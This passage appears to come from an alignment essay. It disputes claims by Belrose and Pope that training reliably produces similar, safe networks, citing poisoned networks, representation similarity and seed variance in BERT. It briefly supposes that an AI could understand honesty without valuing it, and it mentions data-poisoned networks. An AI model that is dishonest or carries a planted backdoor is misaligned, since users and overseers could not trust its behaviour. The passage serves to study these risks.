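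Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks showed that such solutions exist in practice. Belrose and Pope say that these networks are usually close to the normally trained one in weight space. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can't establish it because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances. They take the existence of these nearby networks as evidence that training reliably avoids bad solutions. That may be true, but if so, it is because of how training selects among solutions, not because a barrier separates good ones from bad.

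Moschella and colleagues' result is better evidence that networks are alike, because it comes from comparing what the networks compute. But networks can share representations and still use them differently. The shape and colour classifiers receive the same two numbers and differ only in how they weight them. Similarly, two AIs could have the same concept of honesty even if only one of them values being honest.

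Pope made a related argument in 2023 against picturing mind space as a huge sphere with humans in one corner. He pointed out that real high-dimensional data usually lie on low-dimensional surfaces, and that researchers had trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers. He inferred that the minds people are likely to build vary much less than the sphere suggests. This is a fair criticism of the sphere, but a small number of dimensions doesn't guarantee similar goals, because even a one-dimensional line can connect the shape classifier to the colour classifier.

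A more direct way to check whether training runs turn out alike is to repeat the training and test the resulting models on unusual inputs. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues' versions of BERT, trained with different random seeds, behaved differently on such inputs.
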